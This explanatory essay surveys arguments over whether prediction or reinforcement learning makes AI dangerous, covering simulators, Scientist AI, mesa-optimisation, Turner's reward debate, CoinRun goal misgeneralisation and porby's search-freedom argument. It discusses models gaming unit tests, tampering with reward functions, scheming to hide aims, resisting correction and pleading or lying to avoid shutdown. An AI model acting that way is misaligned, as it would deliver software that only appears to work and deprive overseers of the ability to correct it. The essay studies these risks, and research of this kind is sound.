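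An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the stored label. Half of the documents with a certain opening continue with word A and half with word B. The text after A is easy to predict and adds 0.1 to the loss, while the text after B adds 2.0. A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 on the word and 1.05 on the text after it, or 1.74 in total. If it raises the probability of A to 0.9, the loss on the word rises to 1.20 and the loss on the rest stays at 1.05, because the documents don't change. But if the network wrote the documents itself and were trained with the same loss on its own words, raising the probability of A to 0.9 would cut the total from 1.74 to 0.62, so training would favor writing predictable text.

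Training a language model to predict fixed text rewards computation that prepares for later words, because the internal values the model computes at one position feed into its predictions at later ones. But this training never rewards choosing a word for what it will lead to.

Dai later qualified his argument. He still thought that the loss in supervised learning is usually simpler than an RL reward and so harder to hack, but doubted that anyone should depend on this for safety. He also thought that supervised learning can't stumble on a way to hack the loss, because it doesn't explore. It could still go wrong if the network became an optimiser whose goals involved the loss figure and which looked for ways to tamper with it. Such a network could also cause hacking in RL, where the training process can push towards it as well.

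### Base models as simulators

Early writers on AI safety sorted future systems into agents, which pursue a goal; genies, which follow orders; and oracles, which answer questions. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay, that GPT-style language models are none of these.

On this account, a base model resembles the laws of physics. Physics governs both how a rock falls and how a person runs for a train, but only the person has the goal of catching it. Similarly, a base model can continue a text about a schemer, a saint or a thunderstorm. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator and the things it portrays are simulacra. A simulacrum can be goal-directed while the simulator is not. The same network will produce characters with opposite goals, or a story in which the villain's plan fails because stories often go that way.

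A base model is trained to produce realistic continuations, which are often false, so it is not an oracle. Anyone who wants a true answer has to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is true.

janus supports the account with a fact about training. A base model writes no text of its own during pretraining, so training never evaluates the consequences of its words, and there is no reason to expect it to develop preferences about them. That is a good argument about incentives. Whether the finished network contains nothing but a simulator is a further question, and one that its fluent outputs can't settle.

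### Choosing what to predict

If a language model is a predictor, its safety depends partly on what people ask it to predict. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a model's training data as the output of a camera pointed at the world. A prompt then represents what the camera has recorded so far, and the model predicts what it is likely to record next. They considered using a predictor this way the safest approach then known for getting human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

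Asking a predictor what another AI system would write is dangerous, because that system may be unsafe. One recommendation is to ask instead for the work of people in a world without such systems. But the predictor may still assign some probability, say 1 per cent, to superhuman AI systems already secretly writing some of the text it is given. Suppose someone prompts it with the opening of a textbook far beyond current science. If people would produce such a book in one world in a million, and the secret systems would in one in ten thousand, the predictor should give roughly even odds that an AI wrote it. It may then continue the book as that AI would. This problem limits how far beyond human ability anyone can safely push the method, and more accurate prediction does not remove it.

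Another difficulty is that a camera can be fooled. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a security camera will show a diamond in its vault. The diamond may still be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen with its picture in front of the camera. The predictor may have worked out which of these will happen, but users can't tell from the forecast image. Prompts, similarly, can specify only what the data would show, not what is true.

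Hubinger and colleagues count some RL as a form of conditioning, and the mathematics gives the distinction between RLHF and open-ended RL a firmer basis. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If the earlier policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward is 1 for C and 0 for the others, C's probability rises to 0.45 at $\beta = 0.5$ and above 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$. But a kind of response that the starting model would give once in a trillion attempts would appear only about once in 45 million, even with $\beta = 0.1$ and the full reward.

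As $\beta$ approaches zero, the starting model matters less, and with no penalty the best policy is whichever scores highest. RLHF with a substantial penalty therefore gives a reweighted predictor, at least at its optimum, while RL without a penalty does not necessarily give one. On this reasoning, RLHF with a negligible penalty would be as open-ended as training on mathematics problems. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how accurately models can be described as predictors after RLHF.

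### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a safe predictor rejects ordinary language models as well as RL agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that a network that imitates people may pick up their habits of deceiving, protecting themselves and seeking power, along with their knowledge. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain human behaviour without imitating it. It would have a world model that generates theories to account for the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. People could use it for research, or to check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

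Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a formal version of this argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The central component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a given set of prior beliefs on all the data.

The design changes both the data and the training. Most sources enter the data as records of what somebody claimed. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company declares its product safe. The Predictor learns that the company said this, and has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no update may depend on what happened after somebody used a prediction. This excludes RL with rewards for future states of the world.

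A guardrail checks each answer before release. The Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it withholds it, and the guardrail compares the log-odds. If the chance of harm were 1 per cent without the answer and 3 per cent with it, the difference would be

$$\log\frac{0.03}{0.97} - \log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 1.12,$$

and a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. A check like this fails if the Predictor systematically understates harm.

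The paper's main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor. To cause a serious harm that could not happen by chance, a Predictor would have to make coordinated errors across many questions. The researchers argue that such patterns of error are rare among the networks that training might start from, and that training does not select for them.

The argument depends heavily on that rarity. If a disaster needed 100 errors, each with an independent probability of one in ten, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-100}$. But a neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so its errors are not independent, and one learned tendency to play down risk could produce all 100. The researchers argue that the rarity assumption is plausible, but the theorem takes it as a premise.

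The guarantee also excludes misuse and mistakes caused by missing data. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, which may differ from the truth. The paper states what relabelling the sources must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. The result is a mathematical argument about a design, so it isn't yet evidence about a trained system. Canada has committed C$150 million and Germany has announced €100 million towards building one, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

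*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) collects objections to oracles in general, with Scientist AI as a prominent example. Isolating an oracle offers little protection if its aims already differ from its users'. An oracle that helps defenders more than attackers must already understand something of human values, which is part of the problem it is supposed to avoid. Whoever controls it would also have a powerful resource. Bengio's group answers the isolation objection by training the system so that it is unlikely to develop aims of its own. The group's formal argument does not address control by the wrong people.

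### From text to action

The most obvious problem with the whole approach is that people write with goals in mind. Bengio points out in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a model trained to reproduce their text also reproduces patterns of pursuing those goals, and that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in the text. If a character in a story is about to lose its job, a good predictor may have it plead, bargain or lie. This is harmless on the page, but the character's words become actions if a program passes them to an email account or a command line.

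Programmers have already built such systems. The 2023 essay discusses Auto-GPT, an early program that called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a task over many steps. A later reviewer thought the essay had been partly wrong about agency, because people had deliberately built agents around language models. The essay had predicted that people would try this. It expressed hope that the agents' plans would stay readable, but also concern that developers would train models to communicate well with their future selves. RL on long tasks with tools comes close to doing that.

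People can make a goal-directed system out of a model that has had little or no open-ended RL, and experiments have produced broad misbehaviour through supervised fine-tuning alone. Neither result shows that a base model has a goal of its own that persists from one prompt to the next. A model prompted to play a dangerous character can still do damage, but users can stop the role-play or change the character. Stopping or redirecting an agent that keeps its aims in every setting may be much harder.

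In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio grants that the world wants and is building agents, and that a safe predictor does not meet that demand. He says that in the short term a predictor could improve the monitors that companies place around these agents. The agents' danger would then depend on how well the monitors worked. *AI Safety* accordingly treats Scientist AI as one layer among several.

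### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction can also affect the world without any tools, because people read it. The technical term is performative prediction. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.9, money arrives, everyone works hard, and the chance of success really is 0.9. If it announces 0.1, the money stays away and 0.1 becomes correct. A forecast $p$ of an event $B$ is self-consistent, given background facts $A$, if

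$$P(B \mid A, \text{answer} = p) = p.$$

Several values of $p$ may satisfy this equation, and accuracy alone doesn't favor any one of them. Heitzig worries that any rule for choosing among them would let the oracle steer events.

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal suggests asking what would happen in a world where the AI did not exist or had no influence. Heitzig replies that the founder does read the answer, so a forecast for that other world may be wrong about hers. He would have the oracle report a range instead, calculated by a fixed rule that gives it no choice over the answer. In the simplest case, the range runs from the probability if the oracle said nothing to the value that repeated announcements would settle on. If the founder's chance without any forecast were 0.3, and low forecasts reduced it to 0.1, the oracle would report 0.1 to 0.3, which leaves out the self-fulfilling value of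 0.9. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, but here the range would be 0.1 to 0.9, and the founder would learn very little from it.

Forecasts can influence events, and economists proved in the 1950s that self-consistent public forecasts exist under fairly general conditions. It remains a conjecture that an AI system would learn to choose among them to steer the world. Training on a fixed dataset gives it no incentive to do so, as the example with words A and B showed. That lack of incentive makes supervised learning look safe, but it could disappear if developers kept retraining a model on events that its own forecasts had influenced, or kept whichever version had the best record after release.

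### Optimisers inside the network

Dai's qualification raises a more basic doubt about whether a trained network's objective will match the one it was trained on. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and several co-authors introduced the term mesa-optimisation for the case in which training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss. If the resulting network works by searching for plans that serve an internal objective, nothing guarantees that this objective is to lower the loss. A common analogy is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who have other goals and use contraception.

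The argument applies to prediction as well as RL, because a loss measures only outputs. One network might simply predict the next word, while another might have the goal of gaining influence over the world and predict well to keep developers from altering it. If both give the same probabilities on the training text, they have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't directly favor the first, even though the two might behave very differently after release.

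The idea that a predictor could develop hidden aims about the world is conjecture. Small networks trained on sequence prediction seem to learn internal optimisation procedures, such as fitting a line to the examples in a prompt, but those procedures serve the prediction task. Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, because prediction is so simple an objective that a network can satisfy it without further aims. They still list such an agent among the things a capable language model might be, along with a simulator and a loose collection of rules of thumb. They hope to tell these apart using interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally.

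## The case that reward shapes behaviour without becoming the agent's goal

The main argument for the danger of RL depends on the assumption that a system trained on reward will keep looking for ways to get reward in new situations. Alex Turner, who led the work on the theorem about shutdown and keeping options open, thinks this assumption is mostly wrong. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward changes a network during training and that nothing in this process makes the finished network want reward. An RL agent may still end up with bad goals, but predicting which ones requires understanding how training produces them.

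### How reward changes a network

In REINFORCE, reward only multiplies the parameter update, and the policy doesn't have to see or predict the reward. Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, which may have nothing to do with reward. He later found that this wording doesn't fit every algorithm, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

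His main example is someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite tastes good, the brain releases reward, and the brain's learning process strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. The person might have thought that the evening would be fun, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that a slice close to the mouth was there to be eaten. None of these thoughts was about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza with friends but not on reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetitions could produce someone who cares mainly about reward.

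Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A person who fit this definition would choose to get the brain's reward for eating pizza without eating the pizza. High reward alone is not enough, but an agent can qualify without explicitly representing reward, because the definition concerns only its choices.

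Turner also describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The robot may come to understand that the button causes the updates. Turner argues that it would still have no motive to press the button itself, because training has strengthened its decisions about trash. He adds that pressing the button would only train the robot to press it more and clear up less trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason to avoid the button. Turner thinks people mostly avoid becoming addicts for the same reason.

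This depends on what the robot tries early on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained robot bins the trash in three attempts out of ten and hits the button in one out of a million. In 10,000 attempts it would get about 3,000 rewards for trash and have a 1 per cent chance of getting any for the button. If it instead began by hitting the button once in a thousand attempts, it would do so about ten times, and each press would make another more likely. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

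Turner argues that training can favour agents that get high reward without producing agents that want it, because it favours anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. For example, if the rewarded object is also the only red object in every training level, the training selects equally for reaching red things. Convergence theorems in RL prove that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner doubts that their conditions hold outside small problems. The conditions involve very thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If they held for people, anyone would end up crossing the world for cocaine if it was rewarding enough.

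If Turner is right, designers should ask what a reward will strengthen in the situations the system meets, instead of using Byrnes's test of putting "ruthlessly maximize" in front of the reward. An agent that earned every press of the "approve" button by being helpful might have learned to help, or to please, without learning to value the presses.

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). He had already accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, would maximise reward, and that some people care about reward for its own sake. The essay also includes a remark from the researcher Quintin Pope that the robot might seek control of the button to stop its trainer from changing its values. It would then be seeking power without desiring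 reward, so AI systems might still resist correction even if Turner is right.

### The dispute over Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In 2024 Turner used this argument to criticise Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the founding texts of AI safety. Bostrom claims in the book that RL methods typically create a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He expected such a system, as it became more intelligent, to tend towards wireheading, or taking direct control of its own reward signal. He therefore considered RL unpromising.

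Turner called Bostrom's reasoning nonsense. He said nobody had ever used RL to train an artificial system that deliberately seeks to maximise reward. RLHF, which Bostrom's reasoning would have ruled out, had become one of the best tools for making language models behave as people want. Turner suspected the mistake came from vocabulary. Control theorists in the 1950s reasonably spoke of minimising costs in their own problems, RL researchers later spoke of maximising reward, and Bostrom took the phrase as a description of trained systems. The same idea had led Turner to spend thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking, which he regretted.

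Critics replied that Bostrom was referring to other algorithms. His book describes programs that gradually build an evaluation function, an estimate of how much future reward each state or action will bring. A program that chooses actions by such estimates uses a prediction of reward whenever it acts. One of Turner's defenders answered that REINFORCE was 22 years old when the book appeared, and that developers still train language models with closely related algorithms.

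Bostrom's description of RL agents as reward-seeking fits an agent that plans by predicted reward much better than it fits one trained with RLHF, so he was wrong to treat reward-seeking as more or less part of what RL is. But the success of RLHF is weak evidence against wireheading, because we can't learn what a chatbot would do with access to its reward signal by observing one that has no access.

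### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

Experiments with small agents show how much a learned goal can differ from the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with new levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. The agent sees only the screen. A program generates a large variety of levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

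In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. For the test, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go right, so it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports results for an agent trained in the same way, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent can run into the coin by accident on its way to the end of a level, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points may be due only to skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

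To distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely confused, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$ through a level:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand formula models the path as an attempt to optimise some unknown reward $R$, and the right-hand one models it as the output of some unoptimised rule $d$. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. The researchers diagnose goal misgeneralisation if the agent gets little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. They computed these quantities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on finding a plausible goal that explained the behaviour, and "move right" fit the results of further tests better than "move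 to the wall".

Their other environments produced different wrong goals. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 cases they counted. A third agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent had come to treat a means as something like an end, and a more capable system might come to value money or influence for its own sake in the same way.

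Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere after training on levels in which the coin appeared somewhere in the rightmost fifth. The maze required more variation, and agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. The researchers knew which coincidence to break in each case, but designers of real-world systems may not.

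The CoinRun result supports Turner's main point, because training on a perfectly correct reward produced an agent that didn't pursue the rewarded object, let alone the reward. The result can't test his prediction about intelligent agents, since the CoinRun agent could neither think about its score nor alter it. It also isn't reassuring about safety. Langosco and colleagues argue that a skilled agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents.

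Supervised networks fail in a similar way when they rely on a feature that stops being reliable. A network trained to copy recordings of expert players on the same CoinRun levels would face the same ambiguity as an RL agent, since every recording would end at the right-hand wall. CoinRun therefore gives little reason to think that RL is worse than imitation in this respect.

### Two meanings of reward hacking

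By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. In what he calls reward optimisation, a system tries to raise its reward as an end in itself, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the highest possible value. Many writers treat "specification gaming" as a synonym for reward hacking, but he uses it only for finding an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as writing the expected answers to the unit tests directly into a program.

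Turner argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, and points to an Anthropic experiment in which a model tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He had earlier argued that the boat that drove in circles is a poor model for an agent that decides on its own to pursue its reward, because training had directly reinforced the circling.

Whether a model wants reward or has only been shaped by it matters for predicting what else the model will do, though it makes no difference to a customer whose software passes its tests but doesn't work. A model that hard-codes answers because training reinforced the habit may do so only in similar tasks. A model that wanted the reward itself would have a motive to take over whatever computes it, as in the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. The two are hard to tell apart even when the model writes out its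 reasoning. If it writes that it wants a high reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well, be repeating something it read about AI systems, want reward as a means to something else, or really value it.

Turner did withdraw one argument he made in 2022, that training would rarely reinforce thoughts about reward because a new agent wouldn't have any. A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its RL training begins, so it is more like the robot that starts out hitting the button once in a thousand attempts. He also thinks developers could easily make a model prioritise reward if they wanted to, perhaps just by telling it to.

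He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022 but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from RL. He would count himself wrong if standard RL training produced a system that chose higher reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal. The last condition makes this standard stricter than his 2022 definition, which mentioned only choices. A model that always preferred passing the tests to solving the problem would not meet it if the model never tried to change the tests.

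### Agents that search for reward

Turner's account is least convincing for systems that look ahead and compare the rewards they expect. AlphaZero chooses moves in Go and chess this way. Its network estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search follows many possible continuations and uses these estimates, along with the results of any continuations that reach the end of the game, to compare the moves available now. The program then picks the move that comes out best.

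The pseudonymous writer gwern argues that reward is plainly the target of such a system. With enough search, real wins and losses replace the network's estimates, so mistakes in the estimates no longer affect the result and the network only saves time. Such Go and chess programs also give up territory or pieces when they are ahead, if that makes the win safer. A Go program chooses a move with a 99 per cent chance of winning by half a point over one with a 90 per cent chance of winning by twenty points, because its reward depends only on who wins.

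Turner replies that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without search, so most of its skill is in the network, and the network may have learned to value things that were only correlated with winning. He would call reward the target if most of the skill came from searching directly on the reward. We can't settle this using Go, because winning there is the same as getting the reward.

The CoinRun experiment suggests why the quality of the estimates matters. Its agent had a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned to value a location instead of the coin. A planner that relied on this critic, and didn't search far enough to reach the real reward, would efficiently pursue that location.

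gwern has another argument that applies even to model-free training. Imagine two levers, only one of which pays, and suppose that they sometimes swap. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a swap, until many more updates have changed it. A network that has a memory, and receives its past rewards as input, can learn something better. After a swap it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other, although nobody has updated its parameters.

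This is what a good statistician would do. Say the good lever pays 60 per cent of the time, the other never pays, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 2 per cent. After five failures in a row, the odds in favour of a swap are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.4}\right)^5 \approx 2.0.$$

After four failures they are only 0.8, so changing is justified only after the fifth. A model-free method has therefore produced a network that follows the reward when it moves, which makes Turner's restriction to such methods less reassuring. But this doesn't contradict his account of how training works. Because the levers kept swapping, keeping track of reward was the computation that led to reward, so training strengthened it.

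Another reply, from 2023, accepts that a trained agent need not seek reward but points out that the people who design RL algorithms do seek it. They compare methods by how much reward their agents get, how efficiently, and in how many environments. The reply's writer expected a maze agent trained with Dreamer, a powerful method that learns a model of its environment, to look more like a reward maximiser than the agents Langosco and colleagues studied. Dreamer's designers were trying to build the best maximiser they could, whereas the maze researchers only needed an agent good enough to study. If competition keeps improving the algorithms, evidence from simple agents may become less relevant.

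The same writer imagines aliens who train a captive human to predict alien text by operating on the person's brain after every mistake. The captive doesn't care about the score, but if the aliens leave the answers within reach, the captive has a strong reason to copy them to stop the operations, and may then rebel. Turner's definition wouldn't count this person as a reward optimizer, even though the person would still be a danger to the aliens.

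### Dangerous goals other than reward

Byrnes's answer to Turner is that an agent indifferent to people is dangerous whatever else it wants. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he rejects a hope this answer leaves open, that an agent might be kind by chance, receive reward for it, and so become kinder. If the reward arrives whenever a supervisor smiles, Byrnes expects the agent to end up wanting smiles, because a smile is an easy concept to learn, comes just before the reward, and accompanies it more reliably than kindness does.

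Smiles are also the sort of goal Turner's account predicts, because they accompanied reward in training. Turner and Byrnes disagree less about whether agents will want reward than about whether designers can make something better accompany it. Byrnes adds that Turner's side mostly discusses model-free training without planning, while he expects AGI to plan, so they often talk past each other.

One critic of Turner's 2024 essay argued that if a system would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, imperfect training is unlikely to make it safe, just as a navigation fault is unlikely to put a rocket on the right planet. Another commenter thought wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward, might be an exception. The agent may never stumble on a way to do this, and once it understands that it could, it may choose not to, as many people avoid cocaine. The critic replied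 that the agent would then just have a different bad goal.

The rocket comparison is a good objection to relying on luck, but a weaker one to Turner's proposal to choose rewards for the behaviour they reinforce rather than for what would happen if a system maximised them. This approach could work even with a reward that would be disastrous to maximise, but nobody has shown that it would keep working as systems became much more capable.

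### Training for agency

In his 2024 essay, Turner claimed that more pretraining followed by light RLHF would not plausibly produce a schemer, meaning a system that hides its aims until it can gain power. He explicitly excluded setups that deliberately train a system to be autonomous. One commenter defined light RLHF as training that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new. The commenter agreed that schemers were improbable under these conditions, but put the chance nearer 5 per cent than 0.1 per cent.

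The essay's main target here was a counting argument, which holds that many different hidden goals would lead a schemer to behave well during training, while only a few honest sets of motives would do the same. Training should therefore usually produce a schemer. Turner, drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, even though more than $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions fit those examples and nearly all of them give wrong answers to other sums.

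Evan Hubinger responded that his version of the argument had always counted the parameter settings that implement functions, rather than the functions themselves. Turner doubted that anyone understands networks well enough to do that count. Another critic said that researchers had spent decades selecting methods that generalise well on ordinary tasks, and that this gives little assurance about motives. The addition example shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict what training finds, but not that training finds good motives.

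One commenter asked about putting a powerful system with long internal reasoning through a very long course of RL. Developers would reward outcomes in rich environments until the system learned to pursue specific results in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. He wrote that training for agency might well produce agency, possibly with a broad scope. He thought it more dangerous than pretraining language models, though he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster. Another commenter expected the danger to matter less if imitation could first produce AI that does safety research at about human level, because developers would then need less RL to go further.

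Turner and his critics can therefore agree that outcome-based RL might produce a dangerous agent, and that the danger wouldn't follow from the definition of RL. They still disagree about how likely this is and what goals such an agent would have. It might pursue reward, the tasks that brought reward, or aims it had already learned from human text. The answer probably depends on the use of reward, but also on the starting model, the variety of the tasks and how much the finished system plans.

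## The case that freedom of search, not reinforcement learning as such, is the danger

The label "RL" may be a poor guide to risk if the danger depends on how developers use it. The pseudonymous author porby made this argument in 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, when another member asked whether avoiding RL would make AI safer. He argued that the term covers so many methods that we can predict little about what a system will do from knowing that its developer used RL. He would ask instead how far training can move from the solutions its designer expects.

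### One mountain, two rewards

His example is a two-legged robot that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. One reward function gives a reward only when the robot has climbed the mountain. Another scores every step and penalises even a slightly misplaced toe. Training on either is RL, but with the detailed reward the designer knows roughly what a successful robot will look like, because a robot that moves strangely loses reward along the way. With the single distant reward, the robot can move in any way that gets it up the mountain. If training on that reward somehow succeeded, the robot might walk, or it might exploit a flaw in the physics simulator to launch itself across the world.

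Such training would almost certainly fail, however. At half a metre per step, the journey takes 30,000 steps. A beginner with a 99 per cent chance of staying upright at each step would finish about once in $10^{131}$ attempts, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. porby concludes that RL never works in practice with so little guidance, and that where it seems to succeed with sparse rewards, something else, such as a good model of the world, is narrowing the search. His most alarming case is an impossibly powerful computer that tries every policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This exhaustive search is not RL by Byrnes's definition, but nothing in it would make the winning policy resemble what the designer had in mind.

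porby concedes that RL makes this kind of freedom easier to obtain, because supervised learning usually works from a large set of examples that leave the network little choice. The label is therefore still a rough indicator of risk. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who answered the same question, also thought the kind of RL mattered more than the amount.

Language-model developers already use RL close to the detailed end of porby's range. *On-Policy Distillation*, a company post from Thinking Machines, distinguishes two often conflated properties of training, which are whether the system learns from its own attempts and how much feedback it gets on each one. RL on final answers is like playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. SFT is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation, which Reflection used for Beam,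 adds a teacher who grades every move of the student's own games.

The company built this by changing the reward in ordinary RL code. Each token's reward depends on the probability the teacher assigns it compared with the student, and the student optimises only the next token. Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable", in the sense that a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. This form of RL gives the student about as little freedom as imitation does. But the student is only as safe as the teacher, and a teacher that had learned to cheat would pass that on. A commenter on porby's answer raised the same problem for imitation in general, asking why a network trained to copy an RL-trained policy would be any safer than the original.

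### Turning one kind of training into the other

Next-token prediction can itself be written as RL. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, do this with a very severe reward: 1 for reproducing the training example exactly and minus infinity for anything else. Their framework first builds a target distribution that favours high rewards, and then trains the network to make outputs drawn from that target more likely. In the setting that matters here, the target is

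$$q(y) \propto e^{R(y)}.$$

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the target puts all its probability on the training example, and the remaining step is ordinary supervised training. If the reward also accepts near misses, the network learns from a region around each example. With a general measure of quality and samples from the network itself, training can explore the whole space of outputs. Tan and colleagues consider the severe reward a weakness, because a network trained only on its examples copes badly after a mistake. The same restriction makes the result predictable in porby's sense.

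The connection also runs the other way. Developers often let a model attempt a set of problems, keep the attempts that pass a check, and fine-tune on those. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that this maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when the reward is sparse. The bound can be derived from the inequality $x \ge 1 + \log x$. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the attempts and $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

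$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,R(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The expectation on the right is the usual supervised objective, applied only to the successes. The bound is exact when the new policy equals the old one and loosens as the two diverge. If the probability of the only successful answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the true expected reward is 0.9 but the bound is 0.32. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten the bound, and report that the resulting method is competitive with more advanced RL algorithms.

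*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as a special case of RL with a fixed dataset and a reward of +1 for every example. It also notes that a policy trained only on positive examples tends to stay close to whatever produced them, so further progress requires new samples. Developers who repeatedly sample from a model, filter the outputs and train the model to imitate the ones they keep are effectively doing RL.

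Control problems can become prediction problems too. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model that found short paths after training on random walks. Each training record lists the reward still to come, the current state and the action taken, and the network learns to predict the action. To use it, someone enters the total reward they want. The network acts, a program subtracts the reward received from that total, and the process repeats. On recorded data from simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for a leading offline RL method and 46.4 for plain imitation of all the records. Part of this performance may come from picking out the good records, since imitating only the best-scoring portion often did about as well.

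*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names "stitching" as the central limitation of this approach. Suppose one traveller went from the start through junction X and ended badly, another went from the start through Y and did fairly well, and a third set out from X and did extremely well. Q-learning, a classic RL method that estimates the future reward of each action, finds that the best route is to go from the start to X and then follow the third traveller's path, although nobody has taken that whole route. A Decision Transformer has no example to follow, because no recorded trip from the start ended extremely well. Random walks on a small graph probably cover enough routes to hide the problem. Both methods learn from the same fixed records without exploring, but Q-learning has more freedom to find something new.

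porby likes the Decision Transformer partly because it has to learn what every level of performance looks like, which he suspects would keep its behaviour from collapsing into one narrow strategy. He says he has no strong evidence for this. Adding exploration to the method would also give back some of the freedom. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes a later version that chooses its actions partly at random, with a bonus for variety, so that it can learn online.

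### How much pressure on the reward

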